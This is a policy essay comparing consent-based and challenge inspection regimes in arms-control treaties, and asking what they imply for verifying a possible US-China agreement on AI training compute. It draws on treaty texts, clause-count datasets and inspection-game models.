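# Consent-based and challenge inspections as models for verifying AI development commitments

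## Inspection by consent, inspection by challenge, and what AI developers might promise

On-site inspection is one way states check that other states keep their promises about weapons. Inspectors travel to a factory, laboratory or military base, compare what they find with what the state has reported, and pass on their findings. Inspection is part of verification, which Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* defines as confirming whether actors comply with agreed rules or obligations.

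Arms control has relied on two models of inspection. A consent-based inspection requires the host (the state or company whose site it is) to agree at the time, both to the visit and to access to any given place. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that another party demands on suspicion and that the host has a legal duty to accept. The challenge inspection is much stronger on paper, yet states have almost never asked for one. How well each model has exposed cheating, and why governments leave the stronger one unused, is now relevant to whether anyone could check promises about the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

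People in the AI industry are openly discussing such promises. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank that wants Washington to prepare verification measures in its talks with China. Two months later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the rate at which models improve. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven and challenge inspections in six. Inspection is appealing partly because it requires no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as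 deployable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

Much of the historical record comes from two organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks. These states report how much nuclear material they hold and where. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors then measure the material, verify the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its staff have overseen the destruction of declared weapons, and they visit chemical plants. Any member of the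 convention may also ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection on another member's territory.

### Where a host gives its consent

A host decides whether to consent at three points: joining an agreement, admitting a particular visit, and opening a particular room or file once the inspectors are inside.

When a state joins a treaty, it can consent to a specific number of inspections before anyone has named a site. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

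Work on AI sometimes conflates a state's consent to an agreement with its consent to a particular inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by what they require of a suspected state. It describes "access-dependent" methods in one place as needing that state's approval, and in another as needing an international agreement that includes it. These requirements differ because a government can sign an agreement and later refuse to admit inspectors.

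The two models differ in whether a state may lawfully refuse an inspection. A state that accepts challenge inspections when it joins an agreement gives up its right to refuse later visits. It can still keep inspectors out, but doing so breaches the agreement, and the other parties can respond to the breach without having to prove what was at the site. If each visit instead requires fresh consent, a refusal is lawful and leaves the other parties' suspicions unresolved.

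The difference between the two models blurs again once inspectors are inside the site. Managed access, a set of rules that lets a host hide sensitive things while still showing that it complies, gives the host some say over which rooms and papers inspectors see, even when it had no say over the visit. Inspectors on a challenge inspection can therefore spend the first day negotiating access to a single room. Conversely, a routine visit may be compulsory for the buildings the host has reported but require its consent for unreported buildings nearby. The two models are better seen as the ends of a range, from a visit by invitation, on which the host picks the rooms, to a visit anywhere at short notice with nothing closed. Where a real arrangement falls on that range depends on what the host may refuse, at which point, and what the consequences of refusal would be.

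### Declared and undeclared sites

How much these rights matter depends on whether the cheating takes place at a declared site, meaning one the host has reported under an agreement, or at an undeclared one.

A state might report a nuclear plant and secretly divert some of the material. Inspectors then know where the plant is and have a reported figure to check. They can return on a schedule and leave cameras behind, and the host has to deceive people it has let in. Their difficulty is measurement. If the state builds another plant and doesn't report it, inspectors have no figure to check, and the host only has to keep them away. The search then has to start with informers, trade records or national technical means, which are a state's own ways of monitoring from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Once a lead turns up, inspectors need a right to enter a site the host has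 not declared, and they need to use it before the evidence is gone.

The IAEA's older nuclear inspections were built for only one of these tasks. They concentrated on declared facilities and, Baker finds, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. All the weapon programmes concerned ended or came to light before they had produced a bomb, though Iraq came close. Governments then strengthened the system, partly through agreements known as Additional Protocols, which made it politically easier to investigate a suspect site. Baker counts no known major failure of the strengthened system. That record is encouraging, but it is based on only a handful of known attempts at serious cheating, and a hidden plant that nobody has found would not be counted.

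More frequent visits to declared sites would not have closed that gap. A right to demand entry does little against well-forged accounts at a plant that inspectors already visit, where better instruments and records would help more. An agreement meant to catch both kinds of cheating needs both kinds of inspection. A cheating state may also combine the two methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a state that does forbidden research in a small secret data centre, then takes the results to a large, monitored one for the heavy computing. Inspectors at the large site could see a computation that stayed within the size limits.

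### What there is to inspect in AI

An AI model of the kind at issue consists mostly of numbers, called model weights, that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers start with roughly random weights, then have computers process enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust the weights slightly at each step to reduce the model's errors. A training run is the computation that produces a model this way or trains an existing one further.

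Large runs use thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips, working together in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many proposals try to track these chips because few firms can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines for the most advanced form of chip printing.

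The size of a training run is usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros; runs have grown since. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an agreement's rules apply to a training run. Whether a run crosses it depends on a simple product:

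total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If 10,000 of these chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed, they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months. A facility with 10,000 chips draws around 10 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion. An inspector who wants to know whether a data centre has crossed the threshold needs to know the number of chips, how long they ran and what share of their peak speed they achieved. An error in any of these changes the total by the same proportion.

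The threshold is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, which is what governments worry about. As Daley points out, better algorithms can let a training run below the limit produce a model that the limit was meant to catch, and some newer models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a big run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

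Model weights, unlike data centres, are files. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training.

### A US-China agreement as a test case

Daley also gives an example specific enough to test inspection rules on. In it, the United States and China agree not to carry out any training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips unless the run is declared in advance and monitored. Both countries can continue development, and the agreement is meant to give each enough warning that it isn't surprised by what the other has built.

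National law in both countries would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two countries would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive a limited set of data on how the chips were being used. Its staff would check the data against lists of known chips and other sources, and could ask for managed access if the results pointed to a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Daley also calls for "a rapid challenge process" but does not say whether a host could refuse a request for access, or how much it could keep hidden from inspectors. The choice between consent and challenge would have to settle both questions.

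Daley argues that the bargain makes sense if both countries expect to go on developing AI, if neither believes that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and if the harm from being caught out and having to mobilise in a hurry would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A country that thought its lead was decisive would have little reason to join. Limiting the bargain to two countries is a simplification, because either could cheat by using chips and cloud services hosted in other states.

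No such treaty exists. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The dialogue is also meant to cover the sharing of testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Between that agreement and a November meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). At the meeting, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions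 that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). As reported, none of these steps limits a training run or lets an inspector into a building.

If the agreement did exist, and if it also held each country to keeping the weights of declared models in named places (a promise that Daley's version does not include), an inspector would have three things to check:

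- That no hidden data centre exists with enough chips to cross the threshold. This is a search for undeclared sites. It includes chips still to be made, since new ones could go missing on their way from the factory.
- That no hidden run takes place in a declared data centre. The same cluster may serve customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so the presence of busy chips proves nothing. Wasil and colleagues think that inspections could probably detect a forbidden run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Timing matters as well, because a run of 29 days can begin and end between two quarterly visits. A developer could also split one run among several firms, each of which stays under the limit.
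- That the weights are where the host promised to keep them, and that no copy has left. An inspector can look at the file in the named place. The copy, if somebody made one, could be anywhere.

These checks also differ in how long they stay useful. A data centre will probably still be there a month after it is found. But the other country gets, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning" if it discovers a training run after the model has been finished and copied.

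The nuclear precedents bear on different questions about such an agreement. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come to AI from nuclear policy, complain that writers on AI move freely between verification within a state and verification between states, which have little in common. The IAEA verifies within a state when it establishes that a country's civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and it aims to detect any diversion of a significant quantity of material in good time. In arms control between states, the parties judge whether each other's behaviour fits limits they have negotiated, and there is no standard method. Verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement under which Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of missiles, was extremely intrusive. For the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has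 not entered into force, a worldwide network of sensors monitors from a distance.

Daley's example belongs with arms control between states, since two rivals would be checking limits they had set for each other. However, most of what the inspectors looked at would be commercial property in commercial use, which is closer to what the IAEA inspects. The experience of nuclear safeguards is therefore the better guide to finding a secret plant inside a large civilian industry, though it is less useful for predicting what Washington and Beijing would sign. A state without nuclear weapons that admits the IAEA does not gain a right to send its own inspectors to other states. The United States and China, by contrast, would each be able to demand inspections and have to host them under the same rules, so each would have to allow in its own data centres any access it wanted in the other's.

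## What the treaties let a host refuse

States have negotiated reciprocal rights of this kind many times. Diplomats argued over the treaty clauses with their own countries' secret sites in mind, so the texts are good evidence of what governments were willing to sign, but weaker evidence of what those governments would do once inspectors arrived.

### A chemical weapons challenge inspection, step by step

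Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the strongest right of entry. Any member may request an inspection of any facility or location, declared or undeclared, on another member's territory or under its control, and have inspectors go "anywhere without delay". Members should first try to resolve their doubts through consultation where they can. A state has ten days to answer such a query, but the requesting state can seek an inspection without waiting for the answer.

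Article IX and Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* together set the timetable. The requesting state sends its request to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, and to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The requesting state must name the state it suspects, the airport or port where the team will enter, and the provision it thinks the host has broken. It must also give the size and type of the site and the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the OPCW has to notify the host.

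The inspection then goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members vote to stop it because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the host may take part in the decision. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and because the threshold counts all members, abstentions and absences make that number harder to reach.

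The host learns which site the inspectors want to visit at least 12 hours before they are due to arrive in the country. If the site is undeclared, the host can accept the perimeter that the requesting state has drawn or, within 24 hours of the team's arrival, propose another. The host's perimeter must contain the whole of the requested area, so it can keep the inspectors further back but cannot exclude any building in that area. The host must bring them to one perimeter or the other within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides may then negotiate for another 72 hours, and if they still disagree, the host's perimeter is used.

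The host must still let the team inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, the sum of those two periods. Counting the 12 hours' notice, a host that uses every allowance has at least five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. At a declared chemical plant, however, the host must have inspectors at the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing before they go in may last no more than three hours. The longest delays therefore apply at undeclared sites, which only a challenge inspection is likely to reach.

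To stop a host from emptying the site during those days, the rules require it to record every vehicle that leaves, starting no later than 12 hours after the team enters the country. That still leaves about a day after notification when nobody has to keep a log, and the host makes the early records itself. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph and film the traffic and inspect departing vehicles, subject to managed access, but they may not search people who leave on foot or in private cars. This gap is tolerable for bulky chemical equipment but would be serious for model weights, which can fit on a drive in a pocket.

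Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate how much the team sees of each particular place. The host has to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking account of any constitutional obligations on property rights and searches, and it may take measures to protect national security. The annex gives examples of what managed access permits. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
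- shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers and other electronics;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products of their breakdown, are present;
- have inspectors choose a set number or share of buildings to enter, an arrangement known as random selective access;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

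A host that hides an object or room must make every reasonable effort to show that what it is hiding has nothing to do with the suspected breach, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will accomplish their task.

These rules suit a search for chemical weapons because the evidence is mostly physical. An inspector can test a reactor vessel for traces of nerve agent even if every screen in the building is off. In a data centre, inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. A host with the same permissions could log off the whole cluster and cover the cabinets, although it would still have to show in some other way that the machines were not being used to break the agreement. An AI agreement would need its own standard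 for an adequate demonstration, because it could not copy that part from the chemical one.

The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The host may also refuse any observer the requesting state proposes, but the final report must record the refusal. The report also includes the inspectors' assessment of how much access and cooperation the host gave, so any obstruction becomes part of the findings against the host. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the requesting state bear some of the cost.

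### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA has superficially similar powers, but they depend more on the host's agreement. Its *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the template for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It limits routine inspections to the accounts and to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. Under paragraph 73, the agency may seek a special inspection if it considers that the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for it to do its job. A special inspection can extend to additional records and places, including undeclared places.

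Under paragraph 77, the agency must consult the state at once and may obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state does not agree, the dispute can go to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors or to arbitration, where each side has 30 days just to name its arbitrator. Paragraph 18 provides a faster route for emergencies. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to provide it without delay, regardless of any other proceedings under way. If the agency still cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, the Board can report the state, including to the UN Security Council.

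A special inspection therefore requires the host's consent at first, but the Board can make it compulsory. If the host objects, governments need a majority to insist on the inspection, whereas under the chemical procedure they need a large majority to stop one. The agency also starts the process itself, so no single government has to make the accusation, though the agency needs the backing of a Board made up of governments.

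The IAEA's 1997 model Additional Protocol gives inspectors a further right, called complementary access. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, two hours is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state must give access to any place on such a site. But at declared locations away from nuclear sites, such as a factory making centrifuge parts, a state that is "unable to provide such access" must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

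The same escape clause covers undeclared places. The agency may specify any location in the country, but at first inspectors may only take environmental samples there, such as swabs of dust that might carry uranium particles. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples fail to settle the question. A state unable to admit them can offer an adjacent location instead. The protocol does not define inability, so a state that is merely unwilling could claim to be unable. The state may also use managed access to protect commercial secrets, among other things, but this must not prevent the agency from reaching a credible conclusion about undeclared activity.

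These terms apply to states without nuclear weapons. The model protocol invites each nuclear-weapon state to identify the measures that it will accept, so the United States and China have each chosen their own obligations. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the owner, operator or occupant of a location can withhold consent to complementary access, even after the US government has negotiated detailed arrangements for that location with the IAEA. Officials who accompany the inspectors must observe the conditions of any warrant. American data centres are mostly private property, so an AI agreement would need a domestic law requiring companies to admit the inspectors that the US government had agreed to let in.

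Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), an inspection would establish whether a tremor detected by the treaty's sensors was an explosion. Any member could request one, but it would begin only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council voted for it within 96 hours. An abstention therefore works against the inspection, whereas under the chemical convention it helps the inspection go ahead. The host would hear of the request within six hours, well before the vote, and would get formal notice at least 24 hours before the team arrived. The treaty's protocol requires each member to designate points of entry from which a team could reach any inspection area within a day.

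The host would have to admit the team to an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but could mark off restricted zones within it, each no larger than four square kilometres and together no larger than 50. The vote makes the right to inspect weaker than the one in the chemical weapons treaty, but delay matters less here because an underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive debris that a host can't remove in a week. A finished AI training run might leave no comparable evidence.

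### Agreements between military rivals

By contrast, the American and Soviet (later Russian) missile treaties gave inspectors prompt access with very little room for refusal, but almost entirely at sites on an agreed list.

Under the INF Treaty, a host could refuse entry to any unlisted building. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect suspected sites anywhere, but they dropped the demand in 1987, after Moscow had shown it was ready to accept, because Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. To inspect a listed site, a team could give 16 hours' notice before landing and name the site once it had been in the country for at least four hours. The host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How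 Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty Americans lived beside the factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

START I, signed in 1991 to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, went slightly further. It allowed "suspect-site" inspections to check for secret assembly of mobile missiles, but only at plants the treaty identified. A party could ask to visit other places, but the host could decline. New START, its successor from 2011, dropped the suspect-site category and allowed 18 inspections a year at declared bases and facilities, including some a party had stopped using.

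The two European arrangements allowed inspections of undeclared ground, each with a different limit. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the numbers of tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. A host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site. Inspectors could also request what the treaty calls a challenge inspection, a search of an area of up to 65 square kilometres that contained no declared site. The host could refuse this search if it gave all reasonable assurance that the area held no treaty-limited weapons, so the inspection was consent-based despite its name.

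Under the Vienna Document, European and North American states tell one another about their military forces and exercises. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year of areas that another state specifies, but it can close sensitive points to the inspectors. The commitment is political rather than legal, so a state that turned inspectors away would not be breaching a treaty.

| Inspection | Who can trigger it | Notice | Undeclared sites covered? | May the host refuse? |
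|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it | At least 12 hours before arrival in the country | Yes, anywhere | Not the visit; access to each place is negotiable |
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | As promptly as possible after consultation | Yes | Yes at first; the Board can then demand access |
| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA | 24 hours; two or less during another visit to the site | Yes, at first for environmental samples only | Not on a nuclear site; elsewhere a state "unable" to give access may offer a substitute |
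| Test-ban treaty inspection (not in force) | Any member, with 30 of 51 Council votes | At least 24 hours | Yes, up to 1,000 km² | Not the visit; the host may restrict zones |
| INF Treaty (ended 2019) | Either side, within a yearly quota | 16 hours; site named after arrival | No | No |
| START I (expired 2009) | Either side | 16 hours for most types | Only by agreement | Not at listed sites; elsewhere yes |
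| New START (expired 2026) | Either side, 18 a year | 32 hours | No | Not in normal circumstances |
| CFE Treaty | Any party, within quotas | 36 hours | Yes, areas up to 65 km² | Not at declared sites; elsewhere yes |
| Vienna Document | Any participating state, up to three a year per host | 36 hours to five days | Yes, within a specified area | Not within the quota, apart from sensitive points |

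The notice periods in the table are minimums, and most of these agreements excuse a host that cannot receive inspectors because of an emergency. The last two columns suggest that governments gave up the right to refuse most readily where they had chosen the sites themselves. When they let inspectors go beyond those sites, they usually kept a safeguard, whether a vote, a right to decline, a substitute location or restricted zones. The chemical convention has the weakest safeguard against the visit itself, but compensates with generous rules on what the host can hide once inspectors are inside.

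### Counting the clauses

The chemical convention is unusual when compared with a larger set of agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, maintains a database of arms control agreements since 1817. Its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes several linked datasets, one of which records each mechanism for verifying compliance. In April 2026 about 60 professionals and students spent two days analysing this material, and several teams published short accounts of their findings.

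Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties themselves, a body that the treaty creates, or an existing organisation to which the parties delegate the task. The parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, while international bodies inspect in 47 per cent of those in multilateral treaties. International bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, are in bilateral treaties.

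*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, looks at what triggers inspections. It finds 13 mechanisms for challenge verification among the same 99, nine of them run by international bodies. The paper's percentages imply that international bodies run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. If each challenge verification is a separate mechanism, about two in five of the mechanisms run by international bodies involve a challenge, compared with four of the 78 in which states inspect each other.

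Those proportions fit the treaty texts, but they are weak evidence. The unit is a clause, so a treaty that lists a dozen kinds of inspection counts for more than one that grants a single broad right, and mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent cases. The two teams also disagree on the number of agreements, which Chennery and colleagues put at 31. If the coding follows the treaties' own labels, it groups the CFE inspection that a host could refuse with the chemical weapons inspection that it could not. The counts also cover only what governments wrote down, so a clause that nobody has ever invoked counts as much as one used every week.

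*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure strength as well as number. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the depth of access, the number of mechanisms and whether inspections start automatically. The three highest scores went to START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7), all of which let a host keep inspectors out of any building that was not on the list. The team chose the weights itself, giving most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and built a tool that lets users change them. Coverage of undeclared sites is not among the six features, so changing the weights would not bring it into the score.

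The team attributes those scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and the means to demand rigorous checks from the other. Those conditions have not lasted. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Their category is loose, because they define it by the presence of an independent body with access rights, yet give as an example the INF Treaty, under which the parties inspected each other. The decline is still clear from what happened to the treaties themselves. New START, for example, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

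The missile treaties, which let each side's inspectors visit listed sites at short notice, are therefore the closest precedents in form for the agreement between the United States and China that Daley imagines. Similar rules for AI would open declared data centres to inspectors, but searching for a hidden one would require a right that Washington and Moscow never granted each other in any of the three treaties.

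## What theory predicts about detection, refusal and accusation

A right to inspect deters cheating only if a potential cheat expects somebody to use it, find evidence and respond. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of this problem from game theorists, who analyse decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Their models show which quantities matter, but do not forecast what a particular government will do. Nobody has measured most of those quantities for real states, so the worked examples here use invented numbers.

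### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and a host that has accepted some rules and might gain by breaking them. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons leaving an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The inspector must decide when to use these inspections, because using them early leaves the host uninspected for the rest of the period, while saving them risks arriving after the host has cheated.

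In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a simple game in which the inspector may visit in k of n stages. The host can cheat once, and it learns of each visit as it happens. If the host must cheat at some stage, the inspector's best achievable chance of catching it is k/n. With one visit available over four quarters, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with a probability of one in four. If the visit is still unused, the inspector should use it with a probability of one in three in the second quarter, one in two in the third, and with certainty in the fourth. The visit is then equally likely to fall in any quarter, and the host's chance of being caught is one in four whether it cheats at once or waits to see if the visit gets used.

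The same arithmetic shows that the gap between the three yearly inspections Khrushchev offered in 1963 and the seven the United States wanted made little difference to detection. If 100 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and one of them was a test, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 3 per cent chance of picking it under the Soviet offer and a 7 per cent chance under the American proposal. Under either quota, seismologists would have had to narrow the list first to give inspectors a good chance of finding the test.

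The inspector's best timing changes if the host can cheat repeatedly. Ferguson and Melolidakis give an example with 20 stages and a single visit, in which the host loses half as much by obeying the rules as by getting caught. The inspector should use the visit at the first stage with probability one half, even though doing so leaves the other 19 stages uninspected.

### How much detection is enough

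Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the condition under which a host prefers to comply. The host gets nothing extra if it complies, gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance of detection, the host complies when

p × (b + d) > d

To deter cheating, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. The penalty is everything the host loses if caught, which includes both the punishment and the gain it would otherwise have kept. If the punishment is as large as the gain, inspectors need a more than 50 per cent chance of detecting the cheating. They need more than 20 per cent if the punishment is four times the gain, and more than 80 per cent if the gain is four times the punishment.

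However, a state that cheats does not always lose its gain when it is caught. Inspectors can have a secret bomb plant dismantled, but a state that has trained a forbidden AI model and copied the weights may keep the model. Deterrence then requires p × b > d, meaning that the chance of detection multiplied by the punishment must exceed the gain. If the gain is 10 and the punishment is 8, a 56 per cent chance of detection deters a state that would lose its gain, but even certain detection does not deter one that would keep it. Late detection can therefore fail to deter cheating unless the punishment exceeds the gain.

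In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Ikle concentrated on how violations would be punished. He doubted that the risk of detection would deter a violator unless it also expected the consequences to outweigh the gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the position that country would have held without an agreement, and measures that went further. Work on AI often leaves out punishment. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their comparison of verification proposals ends at detection and does not specify the response needed to deter a violation.

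Avenhaus adds the possibility of a false alarm, in which inspectors accuse an innocent host, which harms both sides. Steady compliance is then no longer a stable outcome. An inspector who felt sure that the host was complying would expect a visit to produce nothing except a possible false alarm, and so would not inspect. The host could then cheat safely. The result is occasional inspections and occasional cheating. The inspector can avoid this by announcing a policy in advance and credibly committing to it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership.

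Leadership is easier to achieve with routine inspections because they take place whether or not anyone suspects a violation. A challenge inspection requires a government to decide, at the time, that the request is worth the trouble, and a potential cheat can reasonably doubt that it will.

Officials have long complained that these models assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what it would get by cheating. A more serious weakness is that b and d are guesses, and ministers in the same government may disagree about them. Avenhaus offers the arms control model for insight only, and contrasts it with a model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the fare and the fine are known. The actual rate of checks in Munich was close to the predicted one. However, fines covered only about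 half the cost of the inspectors, although the model implied they would cover all of it. This was partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

### What a refusal reveals

When a host can turn inspectors away, other states have to interpret a refusal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, shows how much a refusal should change their suspicion. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a host is cheating, and expect 80 per cent of cheats and 20 per cent of innocent hosts to refuse. Of 100 such hosts, 24 cheats and 14 innocent hosts would refuse. A refusal therefore raises the probability of cheating from 30 per cent to 24/38, or about 63 per cent.

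That is a large increase, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that the host is innocent. The inference also depends on how many innocent hosts have something else to hide. The table keeps the starting suspicion at 30 per cent and the refusal rate among cheats at 80 per cent. Its last column gives the suspicion that remains after a host agrees to a visit but before the inspectors look at anything.

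| Innocent hosts that refuse | Suspicion after a refusal | Suspicion after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 8% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

In the bottom row, innocent hosts guard their secrets as closely as cheats do, so a refusal is not evidence of cheating. A data centre that holds military work, customers' files and a company's unreleased models may be close to this case.

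Governments can misjudge why another state obstructs inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before the 2003 war as a sign of hidden weapons, when Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself from being overthrown.

A duty to accept inspection makes a refusal more informative if it deters innocent hosts from refusing more than it deters cheats. An innocent host that can protect its secrets through managed access has little reason to breach the duty openly by refusing, while a cheat may still prefer a breach to discovery. But if everyone treated refusal as proof of guilt, more cheats would admit the inspectors and rely on concealment. Refusal rates therefore depend on how refusals are interpreted, and there are too few known cases to estimate them from history.

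### Whether to ask for an inspection

A government that suspects another of cheating faces a similar calculation. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, divides the decision to accuse into four possible outcomes: accusing a cheat, accusing an innocent state, not accusing a cheat, and not accusing an innocent state. The government should accuse if the expected value of accusing, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is higher than that of not accusing. Two governments with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about whether to accuse because they started with different suspicions or value the outcomes differently.

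A state that requests a challenge inspection also faces the risk that inspectors may miss real cheating. Suppose the state is 70 per cent sure that the host is cheating, and that inspectors would confirm real cheating 30 per cent of the time and never accuse an innocent host. The chance of obtaining proof is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent. Out of 100 such inspections, 79 would find nothing, and the host would be cheating in 49 of those. A clean result should therefore lower the state's suspicion only from 70 to about 62 per cent.

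Other governments may draw a very different conclusion. If they began with a suspicion of 30 per cent and wrongly believed that inspectors find cheating nine times out of ten, a clean result would cut their suspicion to about 4 per cent. The request would have publicly cleared the accused, while the state that made it would have lost some credibility and remained almost as worried as before. On these numbers, the request would make sense only if the benefit of finding proof were nearly four times the harm from a clean result.

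Better inspections would change the answer. If they confirmed real cheating 80 per cent of the time, the chance of proof would rise to 56 per cent, and a clean result would lower the requesting state's estimate of the chance of cheating to 32 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the inspected state refuses, which under a challenge treaty would establish a breach without inspectors finding anything inside the site.

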